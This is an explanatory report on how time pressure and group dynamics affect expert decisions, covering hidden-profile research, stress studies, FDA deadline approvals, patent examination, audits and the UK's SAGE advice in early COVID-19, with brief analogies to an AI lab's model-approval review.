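A group can also choose badly even when nobody suppresses a doubt. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour one option, but the full set of facts, including those known to only one member, favours another. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in the 1980s. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example, to which the table below adds invented details. Three detectives must decide whether a suspect is guilty, and all five facts are equally important.

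| Detective | Evidence of guilt | Evidence of innocence | First opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Motive, matching shoes | Phone was across town | Guilty |
| Second | Motive, matching shoes | Blood is not the suspect's | Guilty |
| Third | Motive, matching shoes | Neighbour saw someone else | Guilty |

Together, the detectives have three facts that suggest innocence and two that suggest guilt, but each detective has seen both of the facts that suggest guilt and only one that suggests innocence. If they begin with a vote, they will find that they all agree and may see no reason to continue.

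Discussion helps only if the right facts come up. If two of the three facts about innocence come up, one detective knows all three and changes their mind, but the other two have two facts on each side. For a majority to favour innocence, all three facts must come up. Suppose that each detective is equally likely to mention any fact they know:

| Chance that a detective mentions a known fact | A shared fact comes up | All three unshared facts come up |
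|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 6% |
| 70% | 97% | 34% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

An unshared fact is less likely to come up than a shared one because only one person might mention it, rather than three. Even detectives who mention 90% of what they know would fail more than a quarter of the time.

In 2012, Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

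In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the inferior option most of the time even when members had common goals and a financial reward for choosing well. Professionals have the same difficulty. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites a study in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to misdiagnose a case when it contained a hidden profile.

Groups may choose badly even when their members share every fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. People whose initial information had been misleading still hardly ever chose the best candidate. They apparently judged new facts by how well those facts fitted their first preference, much as people freeze on an answer in Kruglanski's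 account. Researchers later estimated that this tendency alone would make almost half of all groups fail.

Repetition may make the problem worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to discount arguments they have already heard. If three detectives each mention the motive, for example, the group may give it more weight even though it is still only one piece of evidence.

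The lab in the ten-day example could easily have a hidden profile. Everyone may have read the clean study of the model's internals, while an auditor, an engineer and a security researcher each know of one odd incident that seems minor by itself. Before anyone says whether to approve the model, the leaders could ask each person to write down what they know that others may not. This would bring out the incidents and give people less time to become attached to an answer.

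### Shorter discussions

A meta-analysis of 45 effects from 20 publications confirmed that groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones. However, the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected, and it was smaller still when groups had less than 30 minutes, so shortening a discussion may not hide unshared facts more thoroughly.

This does not show that hurrying a group helps, because the comparison was across studies that may have differed in more than time, and a 30-minute limit puts little pressure on a group whose task needs only ten. A shorter discussion can also be more balanced yet bring out fewer unshared facts in total. If time pressure makes members stick to their first preferences, it should harm a group with a hidden profile and may help one whose first preferences are correct.

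Time pressure could also harm a group by increasing what Kruglanski calls the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is. Members who want an answer have a reason to press anyone who raises doubts to agree, because the doubts delay it. A rule requiring unanimity could increase the pressure on dissenters, since any one of them can then block the decision. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough, though they did not test time pressure.

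Holding members accountable for a decision may usefully slow a group down. Kroon and colleagues asked groups to act as administrators dealing with a prison riot. When members expected to account for the outcome, especially as individuals, they found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and made better, less risky decisions. In a second study, similar effects appeared in groups of men but not of women. The researchers doubted that accountability would help a group that was overconfident about a great opportunity rather than afraid of failing.

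### Losing sight of the team

Acute stress can narrow people's attention, and it may also make team members attend more to their own part and less to everyone else's. *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?* (Driskell, Salas and Johnston, 1999) tested this idea and found that stress made people's perspective narrower and more individual, and that a narrower perspective went with worse team performance. The effect of stress on performance was much weaker once the researchers controlled for perspective. This is consistent with stress harming teams partly by narrowing members' perspective, though something else that changed along with perspective could have caused the harm.

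A nurse in an operating theatre might count the instruments correctly but not notice that the anaesthetist needs help. Each person's work could look faultless afterwards, even though the team had failed.

In a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, Ellis (2003) found that stress also made teams worse at passing information to the right member and retrieving it when needed. Stress harmed retrieval less when members had shared more of the information beforehand, and it harmed passing information on less when the whole team received negative feedback than when one member did. A team may therefore gain more from learning who knows what before an emergency than from being told to communicate better during one.

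### Threat and the leader's authority

In their 1981 threat-rigidity thesis, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations become less flexible under threat. They take in less information and rely more on familiar responses, and authority becomes concentrated in fewer people. This may help when the threat is familiar and the leader knows what to do, but it may do harm when the threat is new and others have the necessary knowledge.

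Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the claim about authority in pairs. If it applies to small groups, stress should make subordinates defer more and leaders defer less. The researchers introduced each of 78 students at a US Navy technical school to a partner by video. The partner, actually a recording, was either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a lower-ranking seaman. On each of 25 slides, the student judged which of two patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer and then gave a final answer. Neither pattern was clearly whiter, and the partner usually disagreed.

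To create stress, the researchers warned half of the students that tear gas would enter the room, though none did, and told them that only their own final score would count for the team. The table gives the share of disagreements in which students kept their first answer.

| Student's rank | No stress | Acute stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the partner's | 57% | 41% |
| Higher than the partner's | 73% | 60% |

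Stress made both groups defer more, by a similar amount (*p* = 0.79 for the difference). This contradicts the threat-rigidity prediction about leaders. Two earlier studies of small groups also found that leaders asked for more opinions under stress, or that groups became more democratic.

The experiment does not show that stressed leaders listen well. Because the slides had no right answer, students lost nothing by giving way, and nobody could tell whether they gave way at the right times. The students also saw their partner's answer automatically, whereas in a real team a subordinate first has to decide to speak.

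Driskell and Salas describe a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. 25% of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. Observers of real crews had also noticed that junior members sometimes kept valuable information from the captain in an emergency. Even if stress makes captains more willing to accept advice, they may have to ask for it directly, because the same stress makes first officers less likely to offer it.

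## Drug reviewers, patent examiners and auditors working to deadlines

Unlike a flight crew, which learns within minutes whether it handled an emergency well, drug reviewers may wait years to learn whether a drug they approved was safe, and they seldom learn whether one they rejected would have helped anyone. They read a long file prepared by a company that wants approval and must accept or reject it by a set date. Patent examiners and auditors do similar work. Researchers have studied all three professions through official records, so the experts and the stakes are real, but nobody assigned the deadlines at random.

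### Approvals just before a statutory deadline

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA must review nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and was cut to 10 after 1997.

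In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched just before the FDA's review deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed how robust the result was. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer period of data, covering the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen twelvefold. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in the twelfth month, and the peak moved to the tenth when the limit changed from twelve months to ten. This is strong evidence that the deadline changed the timing.

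They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest.

| Later event | Ratio, pre-deadline drugs to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (number) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

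A black-box warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 12% of the pre-deadline drugs were withdrawn. The intervals are rough calculations from the published standard errors, and the one for withdrawals is so wide that the true effect could be modest or very large.

Rushing may cause this harm even if the FDA approves the same drugs. Reviewers also decide the dose and the warnings on the label, and they usually settle the label last. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush labels and left too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees on fewer drugs once it had deadlines. It also seemed to consult them less on drugs approved just before a deadline, though this result was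 significant in only one of two analyses.

### Haste or harder cases

The strongest rival explanation is that the drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier to begin with. Suppose that 2% of the drugs that are easy to evaluate and 10% of the hard ones will cause safety problems however long the review lasts. If FDA reviewers approve all the easy drugs early and all the hard ones in the final two months before the deadline, the later approvals will have five times the rate of safety problems, even though haste caused none of them.

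Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. They also matched pre-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. They acknowledge that these steps address only differences that appear in the data. The result also held when they compared pre-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the 1992 law. That comparison is imperfect too, because a deadline moves some approvals that would otherwise have taken a year into the sixth month, and those drugs may be the risky ones.

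One way to avoid this problem is to compare all drugs approved before the law with all those approved after it, so that the timing of hard cases within the review doesn't matter. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues made this comparison in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. We would expect this result if deadlines only gathered the hard cases into the same two months. But it could also occur if haste did harm and something else offset it, such as the extra staff the fees paid for. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

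Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database and concluded that reviewers apparently could not have foreseen the later safety problems from the evidence they had. If so, another month with the same file would not have helped. However, the researchers examined only information that is easy to quantify, and a reviewer with more time might notice something odd in the details of a trial. Clark Nardinelli, one of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 article, co-authored both of these studies, so neither is independent of the agency they assess, though that does not make them wrong.

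### The rush before New Year and Thanksgiving

Calendar dates offer a different test of deadline pressure, because a drug is no harder to assess in December than in any other month. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) analysed 3,312 approved applications in the United States and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of the others, while the remaining months averaged between 7% and 8% each. Approvals also rose in roughly the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

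No agency in the study had a formal quota for the calendar year. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a rush to improve its reported output would not produce a peak in December. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break.

To measure safety, they counted reports of harmful effects. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

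| Approved in | Extra reports, US (95% interval) | Extra reports, EU (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| December | +23% (0% to 51%) | +18% (6% to 32%) |
| Last ten days or so of a month | +24% (8% to 42%) | +8% (0% to 17%) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% (38% to 331%) | −27% (−48% to +2%) |

Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the American results held when the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's market. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month also had more reports.

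Cohen and colleagues tested two rival explanations. The first was that agencies saved their hardest cases for the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review. The second was that companies timed weak applications to come up in a busy December, in which case drugs due for a decision that month should have more reports. The researchers used application dates to work out when each drug's FDA decision was due, and found that drugs due in December had no more reports than the rest.

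These results deal with the problem of hard cases better than studies of statutory deadlines can, but the estimates are less certain than they look. The researchers counted each drug once for every disease it treats. They allowed for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for repeated counts of the same drug, so the intervals are probably too narrow. One of their checks also failed. Few Americans celebrate Lunar New Year, so US approvals in the week before it should look normal. The total number of reports did, but reports of deaths were about two-thirds higher than expected, a statistically significant difference. The very large Thanksgiving figure may therefore be partly due to a few unusual drugs.

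Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They base the lower figure on 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, and about 1,200 adverse-event reports for a typical drug. An extra 20% for each of these drugs adds about 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. The calculation treats every reported death as caused by the drug, although a report records only a suspicion. It also leaves out the benefit to patients who get a drug sooner. The researchers note that if agencies are normally too cautious, laxer review could do more good than harm, though that would be no reason to relax it only in December.

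### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

Patent examiners get a set number of hours for each application. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%, so the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions.

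Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after a promotion. They also found evidence that the additional patents were of below-average quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports figures from their work on 1.4 million applications. Examiners at a senior grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at a junior one, and the researchers projected that doubling all examiners' time would cut the overall rate by 19 percentage points. The projection is less secure than the comparison between grades because no examiner in the data had twice a junior's hours. Doubling a senior examiner's time would give them roughly what a junior has now.

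Senior examiners also have more experience than juniors. Written Description (2014), a blog whose author commented on the paper at a conference, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that experienced examiners grant more patents. One possible reason is that examiners who like to grant patents stay in the job longer. Comparing the same examiner before and after promotion deals with this problem, but it only partly separates the effect of time from that of learning. Experience usually builds up gradually, while the time budget drops on the day of promotion, so a jump in grants at that point suggests that having less time is the cause. However, a promoted examiner may also have less supervision from that day, or feel less need to impress anyone.

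### Audits that have to finish sooner

Auditors check a company's accounts before investors rely on them. In the 2000s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, cut the time larger listed companies had to file annual reports from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. In a 2017 study of this change, Tamara Lambert and colleagues found that when companies had to speed up their audits, earnings quality was lower, meaning that reported profits reflected the business less faithfully.

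The regulator imposed the 75-day filing deadline, so auditors did not choose which clients to hurry. The deadline added time pressure only on audits of companies that had been taking longer than 75 days to file. However, the companies' own accountants lost the same days as the auditors, so worse accounts could mean either that auditors missed more errors or that accountants made more. New rules on checking companies' internal controls also took effect in the same period and gave auditors more to do in the remaining time.

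### Why haste can look like leniency

In all of these studies, approvals were weaker when the work was done in less time. Either the experts were less able to tell strong cases from weak ones, or their threshold for approval dropped. Patents show why a rise in approvals does not necessarily mean that the threshold dropped.

The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner has to find a reason to reject it, such as an older document that describes the same invention. According to Frakes and Wasserman, examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, and an examiner with too little time may grant a bad patent because they stopped searching before they found anything. They may still be applying the same standard as they would with more time.

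A simple model shows how hard it is to separate the effect of having less time from the effect of requiring stronger grounds for rejection. Suppose an examiner with 20 hours finds a valid reason to reject 86% of bad applications and mistakenly rejects 10% of good ones. If the hourly chance of each kind of rejection stays constant during the search, a second examiner with only 10 hours will reject 63% of the bad applications and 5% of the good ones. A third examiner who takes the full 20 hours and distinguishes good applications from bad as well as the first, but requires stronger grounds for rejection, will also reject fewer of both.

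| Examiner | Bad applications rejected, of 100 | Good applications rejected, of 100 | Patents granted, of 200 | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 86 | 10 | 104 | 2.4 |
| Hurried | 63 | 5 | 132 | 2.0 |
| Lenient | 63 | 2 | 135 | 2.4 |

The hurried examiner and the lenient one granted the same number of bad patents, so their granted patents alone would show almost no difference between them. They differed in how many good applications they rejected by mistake, with five for the hurried examiner and two for the lenient one. The hurried examiner's results also look lenient in signal detection terms, even though only the length of the search changed.

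The direction of the error therefore depends on what happens when a search finds nothing. If applicants had to prove their inventions were new, and examiners rejected any application they hadn't finished checking, the same shortage of time would produce too few patents. The lab leaders in the ten-day example face the same choice. If their rule is to approve the model unless someone has found a serious flaw by the tenth day, they will approve it even when the reviewers ran out of time to find one.

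None of the drug studies can distinguish poorer discrimination from a changed threshold for approval, because they follow only approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues left out rejected drugs partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them. Cohen and colleagues could not see when agencies rejected drugs, so rejections may also surge in December. If they do, reviewers are rushing to finish both kinds of decision, and the extra safety problems would point towards poorer discrimination. If only approvals surge, a changed threshold is more likely. The audit study has a similar limitation, since poor accounts could mean that an auditor missed an error or found it and let it pass.

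The patent study comes closest to showing whether time pressure makes examiners worse at telling strong applications from weak ones or only more lenient, because it measures their scrutiny as well as their decisions. Less scrutiny suggests that they had gathered less evidence, which would make it harder to tell the applications apart. The additional patents were of poor quality, but more lenient examiners would also grant weaker applications. To settle the question, a second panel would have to judge both the granted and the rejected applications, without time pressure and without knowing the original decisions.

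### Haste and the incentive to approve

Experts may also approve more when their agency earns money from approvals. In testimony to the US Senate, Wasserman explained that patent examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The Patent Office makes up the difference largely with fees it collects only if it grants the patent, so it has a reason to grant more when money is short. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* treats this as a separate problem from lack of time and proposes a different remedy for each.

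Following patent examiners through promotions separates the effect of time pressure from that of the office's finances fairly well. The office needs the same fees the day before a promotion as the day after, so its finances cannot explain why the promoted examiner then grants more patents. Statutory drug deadlines make the two harder to separate, because the shortage of time and the threat to the FDA's budget arrive on the same date. Even so, the budget depends only on the FDA deciding on time, and a rejection would meet the deadline as well as an approval. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that rejecting a drug just before the deadline is safer for the agency, since it sends the work back to the company and puts much less of the FDA's reputation at risk.

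Cohen and colleagues give several reasons why a hurried reviewer might lean towards approval. Agencies announce how many drugs they have approved and journalists compare the totals, but nobody can count the patients whom a rejection saved. Companies and patient groups protest at once when an agency turns a drug down, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. These incentives are present all year, so they cannot by themselves explain a peak in December. They could explain which way reviewers lean when they are short of time. In that case, the effects of haste and incentives would depend on each other and could not be measured separately.

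Cohen and colleagues propose remedies that change the timing of approvals and leave the incentives alone. An agency could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Or it could hold the drugs it approved in a rush and review them again in early January, before they go on sale. The second plan would delay some good drugs by a few weeks, but it would also let the agency measure hurried approval directly, by counting how often its reviewers changed their minds once the rush was over.

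## Scientific advisers in the first weeks of COVID-19

Unlike drug reviewers, scientists who advise a government on a new epidemic have no fixed deadline, and much of the evidence they need does not exist yet. In early 2020, the British government relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of epidemiologists, doctors, behavioural scientists and officials chaired by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. SAGE held its eighteenth meeting on COVID-19 on 23 March, the day the government ordered a lockdown.

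The minutes record what the advisers believed at the time, so they are less likely to be distorted by hindsight than later testimony. But they summarise what the group agreed and rarely show who disagreed.

### What SAGE believed, meeting by meeting

| Meeting | Doubling time | Belief about spread | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 3–4 days | Half of China's new cases are outside Wuhan | Plan as for pandemic influenza |
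| 11 February | 4–5 days | Eight confirmed UK cases, all infected abroad | Keep the influenza assumptions |
| 25 February | – | Surveillance will reveal an outbreak early | Measures would slow an epidemic but not halt it |
| 5 March | – | The virus is probably spreading within the UK | Isolate the sick and their households within 1–2 weeks |
| 10 March | – | 5,000–10,000 cases; 4–5 weeks behind Italy | Isolate the sick at about 100 intensive care cases |
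| 13 March | – | More cases than expected | Isolate households as soon as practical |
| 16 March | 5–6 days | 5,000–10,000 new cases a day | Add social distancing as soon as possible |
| 18 March | 5–7 days | 2–4 weeks behind Italy | Close schools |
| 23 March | 3–4 days (intensive care patients) | London may exceed hospital capacity within 10 days | Secure high compliance |

The advisers' first estimates were close to their last ones. *SAGE 2 minutes*, from 28 January, put the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects) at two to three. A week later, according to *SAGE 4 minutes* (2020), the advisers complained that poor data sharing was seriously hampering them. They thought China might be finding only one case in 15, and kept using the influenza assumptions because they had nothing more reliable.

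*SAGE 6 minutes* (2020) record that on 11 February SAGE decided not to discuss the reproduction number, the doubling time and other key variables again without significant new data. Two weeks later, according to *SAGE 10 minutes* (2020), the advisers expected surveillance to detect an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak and thought wider coverage would add little. They had low confidence in their models but doubted that further work would change the conclusions soon. They also noted that restrictions in Hong Kong, Wuhan and Singapore could cut the reproduction number to about one, the level at which an epidemic stops growing.

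*SAGE 11 minutes* (2020), from 27 February, describe a worst case in which the virus infects 80% of the population and kills 1% of those infected. In a country of about 67 million, that would mean more than 500,000 deaths. The advisers believed that restrictions could change the timing and shape of the epidemic but would probably not reduce the total number of infections.

By 5 March, British intensive care units had patients with no link to foreign travel. SAGE inferred that the virus was spreading in the community, but *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) place the country in the "containment phase". Five days later, in *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), the advisers put the peak 10 to 14 weeks away if nothing was done. They suggested that people with symptoms should start isolating at home once the country reached about 100 intensive care cases, which they expected within ten days. Whole households would start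 isolating one to three weeks later.

SAGE learned about hospital capacity late. NHS England said on 3 March that it had enough information for its own planning, according to *SAGE 12 minutes* (2020). But on 13 March SAGE was still asking the health service to tell the modellers how many critical care beds it had. The figures were clear by 16 March, and *SAGE 16 minutes* cite them as one reason for advising faster action. Two days later, the advisers warned that COVID-19 patients could fill London's intensive care capacity by early April (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020).

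The advisers' view of what the public would tolerate changed in the same week. On 5 March, they thought closing restaurants and bars would reduce spread but be very difficult to implement. On 10 March, they wanted to weigh each measure's theoretical effect against whether people could keep it up for long periods. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from 13 March, described the evidence for people tiring of quarantine as "not strong" and warned against using it to justify delay. By 16 March, SAGE had agreed to base its advice on hospitals' needs and modelling results, and no longer on limited evidence about compliance. A week later, *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) reported that visits to London's transport hubs had fallen by 80 to 90% over the weekend, while visits to its parks had trebled.

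### Old data and a fast epidemic

On 13 March, SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days old. If cases double every five days, data that old understate the current number by a factor of 2 to 2.6.

This explains much of the error in the estimate from 10 March. If 5,000 to 10,000 people had the virus that day and cases doubled every five days, about 11,000 to 23,000 would have had it by 16 March. At the same growth rate, the later estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day implies that some 40,000 to 80,000 people had already been infected. That is more than three times what growth alone would have produced, though SAGE stressed that the later estimate was very uncertain.

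A constant six-day delay in the data does not explain why SAGE overestimated the doubling time, because it shifts the curve without changing its slope. The error must have had another cause, such as sparse testing or a delay that varied from day to day.

The error mattered because SAGE was deciding how long the country could wait. Over two weeks, cases multiply by 5 if they double every six days and by 16 if they double every three and a half. Both rates were roughly compatible with SAGE's own figures from February. The minutes of 11 February suggest that each person infects two to three others about six days later, which would mean that cases double every 3.8 to 6 days.

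At least one adviser had estimated a shorter doubling time than the group did. Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*, reports that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave him a baseline figure of 4.3 days on 17 March. The next day, with Ferguson taking part by phone, SAGE called five to seven days reasonable. The figures may have come from different data, but a group that records only an agreed range can hide an important difference from the people it advises.

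SAGE's trigger, a chosen number of intensive care admissions, had a similar weakness. The advisers expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to show an effect, so by the time admissions reached that number, many of the next few weeks' admissions would already be unavoidable. An AI lab that agreed to stop using a model after a certain number of alarming incidents would have the same problem if incidents took weeks to come to light.

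### What the inquiries found

In the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), two parliamentary committees examined the first months of the pandemic. They had heard from more than 50 witnesses and received over 400 written submissions (Ham, 2021). *Lack of adequate data and over-reliance on mathematical models responsible for pandemic missteps* (Research Professional News) reports that the committees concluded the government had followed the wrong policy on restrictions for three months, which led to more deaths in the first wave. They ranked the early decisions, and the advice behind them, among the country's most important public health failures (quoted in The New Daily, 2021). Officials replied that they had done what they could with the information they had (Medical Xpress, 2021).

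The committees also found "a degree of groupthink", meaning that official scientists and the government had shared a consensus that made them less open to approaches in other countries. Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who set themselves up as an alternative to the official panel, quoted the passage in its *Statement On The House Of Commons Report* and welcomed the finding.

A public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett went further in its first report, in 2024, on preparations before the pandemic. According to Civil Service World, it called groupthink a "systemic flaw" and held civil servants, experts and ministers responsible. Civil Service World defines groupthink as people in a group thinking the same way. That is much broader than Janis's idea of members putting agreement ahead of critical appraisal, since people who learned from the same plans may think alike without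 anyone suppressing a doubt.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, in 2025, found that all four UK governments had done "too little, too late". They had failed to appreciate the scale and urgency of the threat, partly because the health department gave misleading assurances (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett accepted that ministers had made decisions under extreme pressure. She also accepted that they at first lacked access to the data they needed (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

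She was less critical of the scientists. SAGE gave high-quality advice "at extreme pace", according to the official summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). However, it had no systematic way to ensure it covered enough fields, and it recruited through existing networks from people who could take time off their normal jobs.

Recruiting this way makes members more likely to think alike, which was among the best predictors of groupthink in the historical cases described earlier. The record of how SAGE worked is mixed, though. Its members knew what Asian governments were doing and discussed the results in February, and they changed their advice quickly in March.

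Ferguson took one dissent outside the group, emailing a modelling paper to an adviser in the prime minister's office on 10 March. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he would not have done so if he had been satisfied that SAGE's communications with the government properly reflected his views. He evidently did not censor himself in the way Janis would predict.

On 13 March, SAGE was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Britain did have a second wave, which makes the unanimity look less like groupthink, and Hallett later criticised all four governments for giving too little thought to the possibility of one. The weakness was in what the advisers inferred from their prediction, because suppressing the first peak could still allow time to expand testing and find treatments, even if another peak followed.

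### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March instead of 23 March. That is 48% of first-wave deaths, so the model's total must have been about 48,000.

A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. If an earlier lockdown had simply stopped the same epidemic a week sooner, the share of deaths avoided would be

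share avoided = 1 − 2^(−7 ÷ *T*)

where *T* is the doubling time, in days, during the week before lockdown.

| Doubling time that week | Share avoided | Deaths avoided, of 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 75% | 36,000 |
| 5 days | 62% | 30,000 |
| 7.4 days | 48% | 23,000 |
| 14 days | 29% | 14,000 |

The Inquiry's figure corresponds to slower growth than any estimate in SAGE's minutes. Slower growth is a reasonable assumption because the government had asked people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, and many had started to do so. If they had already cut their contacts enough to nearly stop the growth, a compulsory lockdown that week would have saved far fewer lives. The calculation also assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier order as well as they obeyed the actual one.

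According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry treated speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that nobody can observe the deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented. The modelling also came from Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which had a stake in the debate. But neither point shows that the estimate of 23,000 is too high. A range of estimates for different growth rates would have been more informative than a single number.

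The estimate is also weak evidence of how well the advisers had judged the epidemic up to then, because it measures a delay that began on the day SAGE called for more social distancing "as soon as possible". The delay came partly from ministers and partly from SAGE's own uncertainty about which measures would be enough.

### How accurate were expert forecasts?

Surveys can measure how well individual experts judged the epidemic, while minutes show a group's agreed view. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 surveys of infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020, asking mainly about the United States. They averaged the experts' probabilities, giving each expert equal weight. If one expert gives an outcome a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, the combined forecast is 30%. An expert who expects a much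 worse epidemic makes the combined forecast wider, so disagreement remains visible.

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, tested how well experts judged their own uncertainty. In April 2020, they asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict what four numbers about the pandemic would be by the end of the year. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

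Well-judged ranges would have contained the truth for three of the four questions on average, but the experts' ranges contained it for only 1.8. Experts were still more accurate and better calibrated than the public, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. Most of the experts' misses came from substantially underestimating the pandemic.

*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers made better predictions than other people, but both groups underestimated how large the pandemic would be and how long it would last.

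Human judgment also compared reasonably well with formal models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK, in which people forecast COVID-19 cases more accurately than a set of models but deaths less accurately. Experts therefore had some skill, and their main fault was overconfidence. People are often overconfident in ordinary conditions too, so a crisis is not needed to explain this fault. The surveys had no comparison group working in calm conditions, so they cannot show whether the pandemic made it worse.

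### The slow acceptance of airborne spread

Some errors lasted too long for haste to be a good explanation. Early in the pandemic, health authorities mostly believed that the virus spread by touch and through large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. The alternative was that it also spread through aerosols, fine particles that hang in the air and build up in closed rooms. In that case, keeping two metres apart would not be enough indoors, and ventilation would matter.

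SAGE left open whether COVID-19 was airborne. On 28 January 2020, it listed the route of transmission only as "respiratory", and a week later it noted that nobody knew whether the virus could spread through air conditioning. The World Health Organization (WHO) was more definite, telling the public on social media on 28 March that COVID-19 was not airborne.

In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton that urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated places, and its public guidance became clearer in 2021. Britain was also slow. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) lists the government's slogan from September 2020 as "Hands, Face, Space". The government added "Fresh Air" in March 2021.

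The WHO may have set its decision threshold too high, in signal detection terms, by requiring too much evidence before it acted. Opening a window is easy, so weak evidence of airborne spread should have been enough to recommend it. Other precautions, such as giving better masks to every hospital worker, were much harder when masks were scarce, which may explain some of the caution. Acute stress is too brief to sustain a belief for a year. More plausible reasons are established teaching about how respiratory diseases spread and reluctance to withdraw a firm public statement.

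### Which errors need haste to explain them

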